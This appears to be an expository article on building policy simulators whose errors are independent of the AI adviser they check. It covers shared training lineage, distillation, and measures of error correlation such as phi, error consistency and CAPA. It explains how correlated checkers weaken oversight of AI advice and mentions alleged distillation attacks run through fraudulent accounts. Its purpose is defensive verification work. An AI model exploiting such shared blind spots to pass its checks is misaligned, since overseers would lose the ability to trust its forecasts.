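# Building policy simulators independent of the AI adviser they check

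## How an AI adviser and the simulator that checks it can share errors

A policy simulator predicts how people, or a whole economy, would respond to a policy such as a tax change or a subsidy. Governments and researchers use simulators to compare proposals before anyone commits money to them. A simulator can also check advice from artificial intelligence. Large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, can now propose policies and forecast their effects, and anyone who receives such a forecast will want a second prediction to compare it with. Here, the *adviser* is the language model whose proposals and predictions need checking, and the *simulator* is whatever supplies the second prediction, which may be another language model, a set of equations or a panel of real people.

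Suppose an education ministry is considering a subsidy for families who keep their children in school. Its AI adviser predicts that the subsidy will raise enrolment by 8 percentage points. Officials run the proposal through a simulator, which gives the same estimate, so the ministry funds the programme. The true effect turns out to be 3 points. If both systems learned from the same over-optimistic writing about school subsidies, they made the same mistake, and the officials took their agreement for confirmation. This is *circular validation*, which means checking an adviser against a simulator that shares its *training lineage*. A model's lineage is everything that went into building it, including its training text, starting weights, human feedback, and any outputs of other models it was trained on.

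Shared errors are a problem even when advisers are good. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had six models forecast the results of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized experiments, from plans the researchers had registered in advance. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a unit that puts effects on different outcomes on one scale) over 862 forecasts from 21 papers. Its mean error was nearly twice that, at 0.098, and a few badly forecast papers drive the average squared error. People will reasonably come to rely on an adviser with that record. They will then need a simulator to catch the occasional large error, which it cannot do if it errs on the same cases.

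### Why anyone simulates a policy

Nobody can observe the same family in the same year both with and without the subsidy. Randomized trials address this by using chance to decide who receives the subsidy and comparing the two groups. This gives an average effect for the people and places in the trial, but it doesn't establish what would happen in a district without a trial, or with a subsidy twice as large. Vivalt notes that decision-makers often have no high-quality evidence and have to make their best guess.

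Simulated people can be in both conditions. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a GPT model to simulate survey respondents, writes the effect of a treatment on respondent *i* as

τᵢ = g(t = 1; xᵢ) − g(t = 0; xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the respondent's demographic profile, t records whether the respondent receives the treatment, and g is the model's output. For the school subsidy, one would put each simulated household through the model with and without the subsidy, subtract, and average over households. Larger platforms do the same with whole societies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, treat behaviour as a function of a population and its environment, B = f(P, E). They split a running simulation into two branches, one with the policy and one without, and keep the population and the behaviour function the same in both.

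Both terms of the subtraction come from g. If g overstates enrolment by 10 points both with and without the subsidy, the error cancels, but if g overstates how strongly parents respond to money, the error remains, and a realistic baseline does not reveal it. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) chose prompts by how closely the simulated answers matched those of 5,093 real people in a control group, and found that a closer match went with larger errors in the estimated treatment effect.

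### Inside a language-model simulator

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, describe a small simulator built to predict how residents of the United Arab Emirates changed their movements under pandemic restrictions. They invented ten residents, each with a profile covering nationality, occupation and attitude to risk. For each date, they gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite each resident's profile and the strictness of the rules in force. The model returned probabilities for six kinds of activity, such as going to work, and the researchers averaged these over the ten residents. They then calibrated the simulator by fitting a straight line for each activity to past records, which converted the averages into the units of real mobility data.

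The calibrated system had an average error of 25.75 in the test period, against 32.47 for a conventional statistical model. Without calibration the error was 78.32, so much of the accuracy came from the mobility records rather than the language model's representation of people. When Koaik and colleagues loosened the rules in the prompt, the predicted share of people staying at home fell from 93 to 73 per cent. The change was in the right direction, but they write that such exercises establish "behavioral plausibility, not causal effects".

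However many profiles a simulator uses, they all go to the same model. A profile changes the prompt, but not what the model learned in training about how a poor parent responds to money. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, call the result an "average persona". When GPT-4 played a number-choosing game, it reproduced the choices most popular with people (33, 50 and 66) but picked the less popular numbers far less often than people did. Fewer than half of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed explicitly assessed how much the simulated people varied, and most of those reported less variety than in human populations.

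Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, call precise estimates of policy impact from unconstrained language models methodologically unsupported. That looks too sweeping given Vivalt's results, though Vivalt's models forecast study outcomes directly rather than impersonating participants. Impersonation has a worse record so far. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) simulated the participants of vaccination trials with GPT-4o and four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). Without pilot data from the trial itself, the simulations missed vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points and gave treatment effects that were erratic in sign and size.

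*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for both adviser and simulator. The adviser is a planner that proposes income-tax schedules, and the simulator consists of 100 workers who decide how many hours to work under them. One sample worker is an entrepreneur for whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success". In one version, each worker also judges whether the tax schedule is satisfactory, and dissatisfaction lowers the welfare score from which the planner learns. If Llama exaggerates how entrepreneurs react to tax, the exaggeration can enter both the proposals and the scores. The workers' earning power comes from US census data, which makes the simulated population more realistic but doesn't correct how the workers respond to tax.

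*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests that such scores may be too high. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, and found the simulated users more uniform, more cooperative and often more generous in their ratings. The paper concludes that success with a simulator shows only that an AI agent can handle that simulator.

### Routes by which one error reaches both systems

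Using two different models removes the most direct form of circularity, but the models can still share errors in several ways, most obviously through their training text. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), most language models draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of over 300 billion web pages. Separate teams filter this archive differently but still keep much of the same material. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found that two collections by independent teams, FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, share 9.19 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Turkish alone. The overlap varies widely, and a collection of academic PDFs had almost nothing in common with the other Arabic sources in the same comparison. But two collections can carry the same error without sharing any pages. If most writing about school subsidies concerns programmes that worked, either collection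 could lead a model to expect 8 points.

Developers also save money by starting from an existing model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what a model produces. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and trains them further, but not if it only copies the architecture or code. An adviser and a simulator built from the same base model both start with its mistakes, and further training on, say, education statistics may correct only some of them. Records of which model another was built from are often missing. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement that more than 60 per cent of the models there have no documented parent.

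Errors can pass between models with unrelated weights through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) found that distilled models for images and text inherit the teacher's biases and failure modes, and *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) cites earlier evidence that distillation makes language models more alike. Distillation also happens between companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Buying the adviser and the simulator from different companies therefore does not ensure that they have separate lineages.

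Human feedback may be another source of shared error, though the evidence for this is thinner. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and raters with similar instructions may reward similar answers, such as hopeful ones about social programmes. Taillandier and colleagues suggest that this adjustment may push simulated people towards socially approved responses, but they say this needs to be tested directly.

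Even a simulator that contains no language model can share the adviser's errors, through calibration data or shared theory. Suppose a pilot in one unusually responsive district measured an effect of 8 points. The adviser is trained on the pilot's report, the simulator's builders tune its parameters to match the result, and both systems then predict 8 points for the whole country. Shared theory is a more diffuse source of error, since the economists who write a simulator's equations may also have written the papers from which the adviser learned economics.

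Climate scientists have long experience of shared errors in models that teams write by hand. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, pointed out that modelling groups had shared methods and results for years, and concluded that the spread between their models probably understated the real uncertainty. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in a review titled *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, add that groups also share literature, evaluation data and sections of code. They cite Julien Boé's finding that sharing a single identical component, such as the ocean or the sea ice, measurably affected how close two models' results were.

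Documentation is usually not enough to rule these routes out. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 language-model releases on 24 criteria for disclosing how developers carried out the main training. The average score was 8.9. All 41 releases had public weights, and 14 also gave substantial access to training data and code, but none met the criterion on overlap between training data and test data.

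### Different inputs and different mistakes

Even if the ministry found a simulator that shared no sources with the adviser, the two could still make the same mistakes. The simulator would have *independence of origin*, meaning different inputs, but a check needs *independence of errors*, meaning different mistakes. For example, the adviser might have learned about subsidies from press reports that count sign-ups, while the simulator is a panel of parents who say whether they would enrol their children. If sign-ups and stated intentions both exceed attendance, both predictions will be too high.

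The philosophers of science Stegenga and Menon (2017) make the same distinction in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, between "ontic" and probabilistic independence. Lines of evidence are ontically independent if they rest on different materials, assumptions or theories. They are probabilistically independent if, given the truth of the hypothesis, one tells you nothing more about the other. Stegenga and Menon show that ontically independent pieces of evidence can together support a hypothesis less than each piece does alone.

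Methods that seem different can also agree on a result that comes from the methods rather than from the thing being studied. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a structure in bacteria, the mesosome, with both electron and light microscopes and after preparing samples in several ways. Most scientists now regard it as an artefact, partly because of evidence from newer preparation methods.

An adviser and a simulator can safely share accurate information, such as a correct enrolment register. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that models ought to agree where observations are strong, and Stegenga and Menon worry only about shared assumptions that might be false. Similar outputs therefore don't establish that two systems share errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports strikingly similar open-ended answers from different model families, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*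 (2026) attributes much of that similarity to the models answering the same prompt. The relevant quantity for a policy check is each system's error, meaning its prediction minus the true effect, which is +5 for both systems in the school example.

When a simulator shares an AI adviser's errors, its agreement is weak evidence because it would probably have agreed even if the adviser was wrong. For example, the claim that the subsidy will raise enrolment by at least 6 points might start at even odds, with the adviser predicting such an effect in 80 per cent of cases where the claim is true and 20 per cent of those where it is false. The adviser's prediction multiplies the odds by 4, which makes the claim 80 per cent likely. If an equally accurate simulator with independent errors agrees, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If the simulator always reproduces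 the adviser's answer, its agreement leaves the claim at 80 per cent. If it repeats the adviser's correct predictions 90 per cent of the time and its false alarms 60 per cent of the time, its agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, which makes the claim about 86 per cent likely.

Full independence may not be achievable. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that one well-known case for trusting results on which several models agree fails because it requires a kind of probabilistic independence that is not feasible. A simulator that shares only some of the adviser's errors can still be enough for a ministry, because it adds information. How much it adds depends on how strongly its errors still correlate with the adviser's, and Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, insist that any discussion of independence start from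 a clear statistical definition.

### Four kinds of simulator

Four approaches may produce mistakes that differ from the adviser's. A developer can train a language model on text outside the adviser's training data. An agent-based model uses no language model and simulates many separate households or firms that follow stated rules, with parameters fitted to data. A mechanistic economic model calculates responses from equations for budgets, choices and markets. In a held-out human panel, real people respond to the policy or a description of it, and developers don't use their answers to train the adviser or build any other simulator.

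Most proponents of these methods had aims other than checking an AI adviser, so using the methods as independent checks is an inference from their work. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large collection of text for training language models, built to provide openly licensed material. The collection contained less than 2 per cent of the pages from the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, a standard web collection. That small overlap is useful for separating lineages, but it was not the reason for the project. Economists built agent-based and mechanistic models to study economies, and survey researchers recruited panels to measure opinion.

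## Measuring error correlation when outcomes are known

The ministry can measure how far any simulator shares the adviser's errors by running both systems on policies that governments have already tried, which is called a *backtest*. For each past policy, officials need the adviser's prediction, the simulator's prediction and the measured effect, or *reference*. Neither system should have seen the reference in training. *Error correlation* is the extent to which the two systems go wrong on the same policies and in the same direction, beyond what their separate error rates would produce by chance. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can produce quite different results for the same pair of systems.

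### Right or wrong on 100 past policies

Suppose the ministry has records of 100 past policies and asks both systems only whether each one raised enrolment. Each system is wrong about 30 of them.

| | Simulator right | Simulator wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 61 | 9 | 70 |
| Adviser wrong | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If the systems erred independently, both would be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of the policies. In fact both are wrong on 21. The *phi coefficient* puts this excess on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases:

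φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p₁₂ is the share of cases on which both are wrong. Here φ = (0.21 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.57. (The denominator is 0.3 × 0.7, and it equals the joint error rate only by coincidence.) Phi is the ordinary Pearson correlation, computed on records that hold 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

The rate at which two systems agree is a poor measure of error correlation because it also rises with accuracy, as accurate systems are often both right. The two systems in the table agree on 82 policies and have a phi of 0.57. Two fully independent systems that are each right 90 per cent of the time also agree on 82 policies out of 100, because both are right on 81 and both are wrong on 1, but their phi is 0. An official who knew only the figure of 82 per cent couldn't tell a good check from a poor one.

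The formula for phi also works in reverse. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who study pairs of language models that accept the same false claim, write the joint error rate as

p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term depends only on the error rates and the second adds the effect of correlation, so a more accurate simulator can reduce joint errors without being more independent. Joint errors can also vary widely when accuracy is fixed. In their example, where the two systems have error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, both err in 0.5 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, and in 5 per cent if the more accurate system errs only when the other does.

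When the adviser and simulator have different error rates, phi cannot reach 1, so a useless check can look respectable. Suppose that, out of 100 policies, the adviser is wrong on 10 and the simulator is wrong on 30, including all of the adviser's 10. The simulator catches none of the adviser's errors, yet phi is only 0.51. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also divide phi by the highest value the two error rates allow, which gives 1 here. A ministry comparing simulators of unequal accuracy would benefit from looking at both figures.

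### How many predictors the pair is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turns phi into an *effective number of predictors*, the number of fully independent predictors that would carry as much information as the correlated group. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey samples:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ̄),

where k is the number of predictors and φ̄ is the average phi over all pairs. For the adviser and simulator in the table, this gives 2/(1 + 0.57) = 1.27. The ministry pays for a second predictor and gets about a quarter of one.

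If k predictors have errors with the same variance σ² and the same pairwise correlation φ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For independent predictors, it would be σ²/k. Setting the first expression equal to σ²/n_eff gives Kish's formula. n_eff can therefore never exceed 1/φ, so with φ = 0.57, no number of equally correlated simulators would be worth more than 1.75 independent predictors.

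Two predictors have a single correlation, but a ministry that runs three language models and a human panel will probably find that the language models correlate more strongly with one another than with the panel. Kohli checks for this by dividing k by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when the predictors are uncorrelated and k when they are identical. If the result is far from the estimate based on the average phi, the correlations are uneven in a way that the average doesn't show. n_eff describes what averaging the predictions would achieve, not how many adviser errors the simulator exposes, which is 9 out of 30 in the table.

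### Error consistency

A close relative of phi comes from research on vision. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures as people do. Their measure, *error consistency*, starts from the share of cases on which two systems are both right or both wrong (c_obs) and subtracts the share that independent systems of the same accuracy would reach (c_exp):

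κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. For the 100 policies, c_obs is 0.82 and c_exp is 0.58, so κ = 0.24/0.42 = 0.57. Error consistency and phi always coincide when the error rates are equal.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ using a simulator that copies the adviser's result, right or wrong, with some probability and otherwise responds independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the copying probability. The ministry's adviser and simulator behave as if the simulator copied the adviser on 57 per cent of policies and responded independently on the rest.

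When accuracies differ, κ can't be read that way. For the simulator that repeats all 10 of the adviser's errors and adds 20 of its own, κ is 0.41. If exactly one of the systems is never wrong, κ is 0 however the other performs, and if both are perfect it is undefined. Klein and colleagues also show that the estimate is noisy. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, and for very accurate systems with few cases the estimates tended to be too low. A ministry with a good adviser and a short list of past policies could therefore conclude that its simulator errs independently when it has seen too few errors to tell.

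Researchers disagree somewhat about which of the two measures to use. Geirhos and colleagues reject correlation as a measure of agreement, while Kohli objects that kappa-type measures mix up how common errors are with how dependent they are. Phi seems the better choice for checking an adviser because calculating the joint error rate and applying Kish's formula both require it.

### Which wrong answer

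Neither phi nor error consistency depends on which wrong answers the systems gave. With a yes-or-no question this makes no difference, since two systems that are both wrong must have given the same answer. But if the ministry asks which of four subsidy designs would work best, the adviser and simulator could choose different bad designs. Officials would then see the disagreement and look again, whereas they would miss the error if both systems chose the same bad design.

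*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures error correlation as the share of identical answers among the cases where both systems are wrong. If the ministry's two systems picked the same bad design on 14 of their 21 joint errors, the rate would be 0.67. The natural comparison is with random choice among the wrong options. Each of the ministry's questions has three, so random picks would match a third of the time. On one of the paper's question sets, where most questions had ten options, the random rate was 0.127.

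Random choice is probably too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more common than others. If one bad design accounts for 60 per cent of mistaken choices and the other two account for 20 per cent each, two systems that choose independently will pick the same bad design 44 per cent of the time when both are wrong (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04). The rate also doesn't measure how often both systems are wrong. Two systems could give the same wrong answer every time they are both wrong, but both be wrong on only 3 policies in 100.

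The layout of a question can produce matching errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models on multiple-choice questions. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the errors followed the letter instead of the content. Most of this pattern came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it may matter little for a strong adviser. Still, rotating the options takes little effort and shows whether letter preference is causing the matching errors.

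Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine these considerations in one measure, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* or CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency,

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

but the two ingredients are different. For each case, one multiplies the probabilities that the two systems give to the same option and adds up the products over all options; c_obs is the average of these sums. It is the chance that the systems would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The chance term is

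c_exp = q̄₁q̄₂ + (1 − q̄₁)(1 − q̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1),

where q̄₁ and q̄₂ are the average probabilities that the systems give to the correct option, and n is the number of options in a case. The factor 1/(n − 1) reflects an assumption that independent systems spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, so CAPA has the same trouble with tempting wrong answers as the simpler rate.

When a system supplies only a choice, that choice gets probability 1. For the ministry's question about four designs, c_exp is then 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. CAPA is 0.63 if the two systems chose the same bad design on all 21 joint errors, and 0.33 if they did so on only 7. Error consistency is 0.57 in both cases.

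Using the probabilities can change the result greatly. Goel and colleagues give an example with two cases and two options, which one can read as two policies that either raise enrolment or don't. The adviser gives the first policy a 90 per cent chance of raising enrolment and the second 80 per cent, while the simulator gives them 70 and 60 per cent. Only the first policy works. Both systems are therefore right about the first policy and wrong about the second, so error consistency is at its maximum of 1. CAPA is 0.21, because the simulator was much less sure.

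However, a low CAPA may mean that the systems are unsure of their answers rather than that they are independent. If an adviser always gives 60 per cent to its favoured answer on a yes-or-no question and is right 70 per cent of the time, comparing it with an exact copy of itself gives a c_obs of 0.52, a c_exp of 0.503 and a CAPA of only 0.03, although the copy repeats every error. Computing CAPA a second time from the favoured answers alone guards against mistaking uncertainty for independence, since the copy then scores 1. This version is also practical for simulators that produce a single answer, as many equation-based models do.

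### Errors with a size and a direction

Policy forecasts are often numbers, and turning them into right-or-wrong records loses information. Suppose officials count any forecast more than 2 points off as wrong. If the adviser overshoots by 5 points and the simulator undershoots by 5, the table records a joint error, yet a 10-point gap between two forecasts would have alerted anybody. It is better to keep the errors as signed numbers and compute their Pearson correlation across policies:

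r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²),

where aᵢ and sᵢ are the adviser's and simulator's errors on policy i, and ā and s̄ are their averages. Kim and colleagues did this for models that rated how well job applicants fitted a post, subtracting a human rating from each model's rating. The errors have to be in a common unit, and the reference has to be fairly precise, because any noise in it enters both errors and makes them look more alike.

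The formula subtracts each system's average error, which can hide the most damaging kind of shared mistake. Suppose that on four policies the adviser's errors are +4, +6, +4 and +6 points and the simulator's are +4, +4, +6 and +6. The correlation is 0, so by Kish's formula the ministry has two full predictors. Yet both systems overstate every effect, by 5 points on average, and averaging their predictions does not reduce that average error. If ā and s̄ are not subtracted, the formula gives 0.96. Anyone who reports r should also report the average errors.

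A few extreme cases can also dominate r. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates, some of enormous quantities. Errors correlated at 0.827 on average between pairs of models, but only at 0.64 to 0.67 under methods less sensitive to extremes, such as capping the largest errors or correlating their ranks. Policy effects rarely span so many orders of magnitude, but one badly forecast programme in a backtest of 20 could still dominate r.

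### Hard cases and shared lineage

Two systems with nothing in common will still fail together on policies that are hard to predict. Software engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams each write their own version. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered the population of programs that developers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the proportion that would fail on input x. For the ministry, x is a policy and θ(x) is the chance that a simulator drawn at random from all those that might be built gets that policy wrong.

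Draw two simulators independently. On a given policy x they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over policies gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over policies and Var is the variance. The first term is what independence predicts, and the excess equals the variance of difficulty. Variance is never negative, so the excess vanishes only if every policy is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If chance picks the condition, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so 26 per cent of the time rather than 25.

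The excess is much larger when a few cases are very hard. Let θ be 0.01 on 90 per cent of policies and 0.5 on the remaining 10 per cent. The average failure rate is 0.059, so under independence joint failures would occur on 0.35 per cent of policies. They actually occur on 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5 per cent, about 7 times as many. Phi is 0.39 even with no shared lineage. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found a similar effect in practice in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They counted 429 coincident failures among 48 AI-written programs, compared with 115 expected under independence, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

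Sorting the policies by difficulty is one way to separate the effect of difficulty from that of lineage. Suppose 40 of the ministry's 100 policies are hard, and each system is wrong on 24 of them and on 6 of the 60 easy ones. If the systems' errors were independent within each group, we would expect 14.4 joint errors among the hard policies and 0.6 among the easy ones, or 15 in all. The ministry observed 21. Of the 12 joint errors beyond the original 9, difficulty accounts for 6, and the other 6 need another explanation, such as shared lineage. Kohli turns this into a significance test by shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty thousands of times. The shuffled records had an average phi of 0.06, compared with 0.39 in the real ones.

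The weak point is deciding which policies are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, using a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Adjusting for difficulty greatly reduced the measured correlations between language models, and some turned slightly negative. But their second experiment showed that low adjusted correlations can be misleading. When they estimated difficulty from a single family of models, the family's shared mistakes were attributed to hard questions, so its members looked independent. The correlation reappeared when they added other kinds of models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any correlation.

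If a ministry labelled a policy hard whenever most language models got it wrong, it would mistake errors common in web text for signs of difficulty. Kohli avoided this problem by measuring difficulty from the disagreement among 100 human annotators per item. For policies, the spread of expert forecasts could serve the same purpose, though experts who have read the same literature as the models are not a fully independent standard either.

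A joint error misleads the ministry whatever its cause. The cause probably doesn't matter for judging a particular pair of systems, since the total correlation determines how many errors go undetected, but it does matter for deciding what to change. Training the systems on separate text can remove errors that came from shared text, but it won't make an inherently unpredictable policy predictable.

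### When two methods find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both systems from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to systems built by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The chance that both fail becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

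The excess is now a covariance, which can be negative if the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. If the earlier numbers hold but A and B each find a different tenth of policies hard, each method still fails on 5.9 per cent of policies. Joint failures drop to about 0.11 per cent, which is less than a third of the rate expected under independence and roughly one twenty-third of the rate when both find the same policies hard.

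The theoretical argument for a different kind of simulator is that it may do badly on different policies from the adviser. A second language model may well do badly on the same ones, such as those that attracted misleading press coverage. There is no reason those policies would be especially hard for a model made of budget equations, although it might do badly where families care about something other than money. The two sets of hard policies could still overlap, since a policy with few precedents may be difficult for every method.

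Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The correlation between two groups of programmers was positive in one experiment and negative in another, which they describe as rather contrived. Even without a negative covariance, two equally reliable methods whose difficulties differ at all will on average produce systems that fail together less often than two systems built by the same method. The gain can disappear if the second method is much less reliable. These results are averages over all the systems that a method might produce, so the ministry still has to measure the pair it has.

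### Choosing a measure for the policy question

If the ministry only wants to know whether a policy will help or harm, phi calculated from right-or-wrong records is enough, and it can be used directly to calculate the effective number of predictors. The same-wrong-answer rate is useless here because, with only two possible answers, two systems that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the rate is always 100 per cent. Once "no clear effect" becomes a third answer, CAPA is more informative because it distinguishes between different wrong answers, and officials would notice if one system forecast harm and the other no effect.

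When the size of an effect matters, as it does for budgets and cost-benefit comparisons, the right starting point is the correlation of signed errors, together with each system's average error.

If the systems rank several designs but the ministry will fund only the best one, it can treat each system's top choice as a multiple-choice answer and use CAPA or the same-wrong-answer rate. If it needs the full order, it can record whether each system ordered each pair of designs correctly, then compute phi on those records. Because the pairs overlap, the three comparisons from three designs provide less evidence than three independent cases would.

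A system can misjudge the size of effects and still rank them correctly. *UOL@IDEM at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026), which predicted how difficult words are for language learners, found that models often put words in the right order while squeezing their scores towards the middle. Suppose three subsidies have true effects of 1, 3 and 8 points, and the adviser and the simulator both predict 3, 4 and 5. Their signed errors correlate perfectly, but both rank the subsidies correctly. A ministry choosing one subsidy would still pick the best, though it would expect 5 points and get 8. It would be worse if both systems overstated every option by 5 points. The ranking would still be perfect, so no measure based on ranks would reveal that a top subsidy predicted to deliver 8 points would deliver only 3.

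## The case for language models trained on separate text

The most direct way to keep an adviser's mistakes out of a simulator is to train the simulator on different text. Officials could still describe any policy to it in words, because it would be a language model. If the ministry decides to pay its school subsidy to mothers by mobile phone, and to stop paying when a child misses more than a week of classes, someone can type in the new conditions without writing an equation for how mothers and fathers spend money differently. Unlike with an ordinary language model, the builder controls the text it learns from.

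Commercial models don't give users control over the training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes modern models as "all closely related to one another" because they were all trained on the web, directly or through other models' outputs. A model trained without web text would therefore be a better check on an AI adviser.

People have built language models on restricted text, though mostly for reasons other than checking an AI adviser. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built the models in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* to remove *lookahead bias*, the unfair advantage a model has in a backtest when its training text already covers the outcome. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth built theirs in *History LLMs* to study what people believed in the past, and they argue that no prompt can fully remove a modern model's hindsight. Both projects still show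 how far a builder can control a model's training text, and the drawbacks of doing so.

### Ways to divide the text

Most builders divide text by date. To build ChronoGPT, He and colleagues trained a model on text from before 2000, then continued training it on later text and saved a version for every year up to 2024. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) later taught it to follow instructions. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted the pages of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web collection, by the year in which Common Crawl saved them. A page saved in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain anything written after that year.

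Other models have much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Göttlich and colleagues' Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and Levine and colleagues' talkie has a cutoff at the end of 1930.

A builder can also divide text by language. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on 12,262 books in Classical Chinese, and Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained several on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Both limited the text by date as well as language. Language alone does not fully separate texts, because some are translations, including 696 of the 2,714 documents that Kocur took from a library of transcribed literature. Many advisers also learn from several languages, so an adviser may have already learned from Polish text that is new to the simulator's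 builder.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens of text | Cutoff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | near 1.8 billion | 7 billion, plus 65 billion from 2000 on | yearly, 1999–2024 | He and colleagues |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion each | about 100 billion each | yearly, 2013–2024 | Yan and colleagues |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | Luo and colleagues |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | several, 1913–1946 | Luo and colleagues |
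| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | Levine and colleagues |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.24 billion | 1840 | Liu |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 349 million | 6.7 billion | 1918 | Kocur |

Text divided by licence or publisher can still be recent. Common Corpus, the openly licensed collection, has very few pages from the web's largest sites. But every developer is free to use open text, so the adviser has probably been trained on it too. A publisher that has never let AI developers use its archive would be a better source, if it agreed to supply the simulator. Licences also overlap with dates. Levine and colleagues chose 1930 because works up to then are in the public domain in the United States.

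Another option is to divide the text by domain, for example by training one model on court opinions and another on scientific papers. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained separate expert models on eight domains to make training more efficient, then combined their predictions. Experts trained on random portions of the data performed poorly when combined. Random portions would also be a problem for a policy check, because each would contain much the same mix of claims about subsidies.

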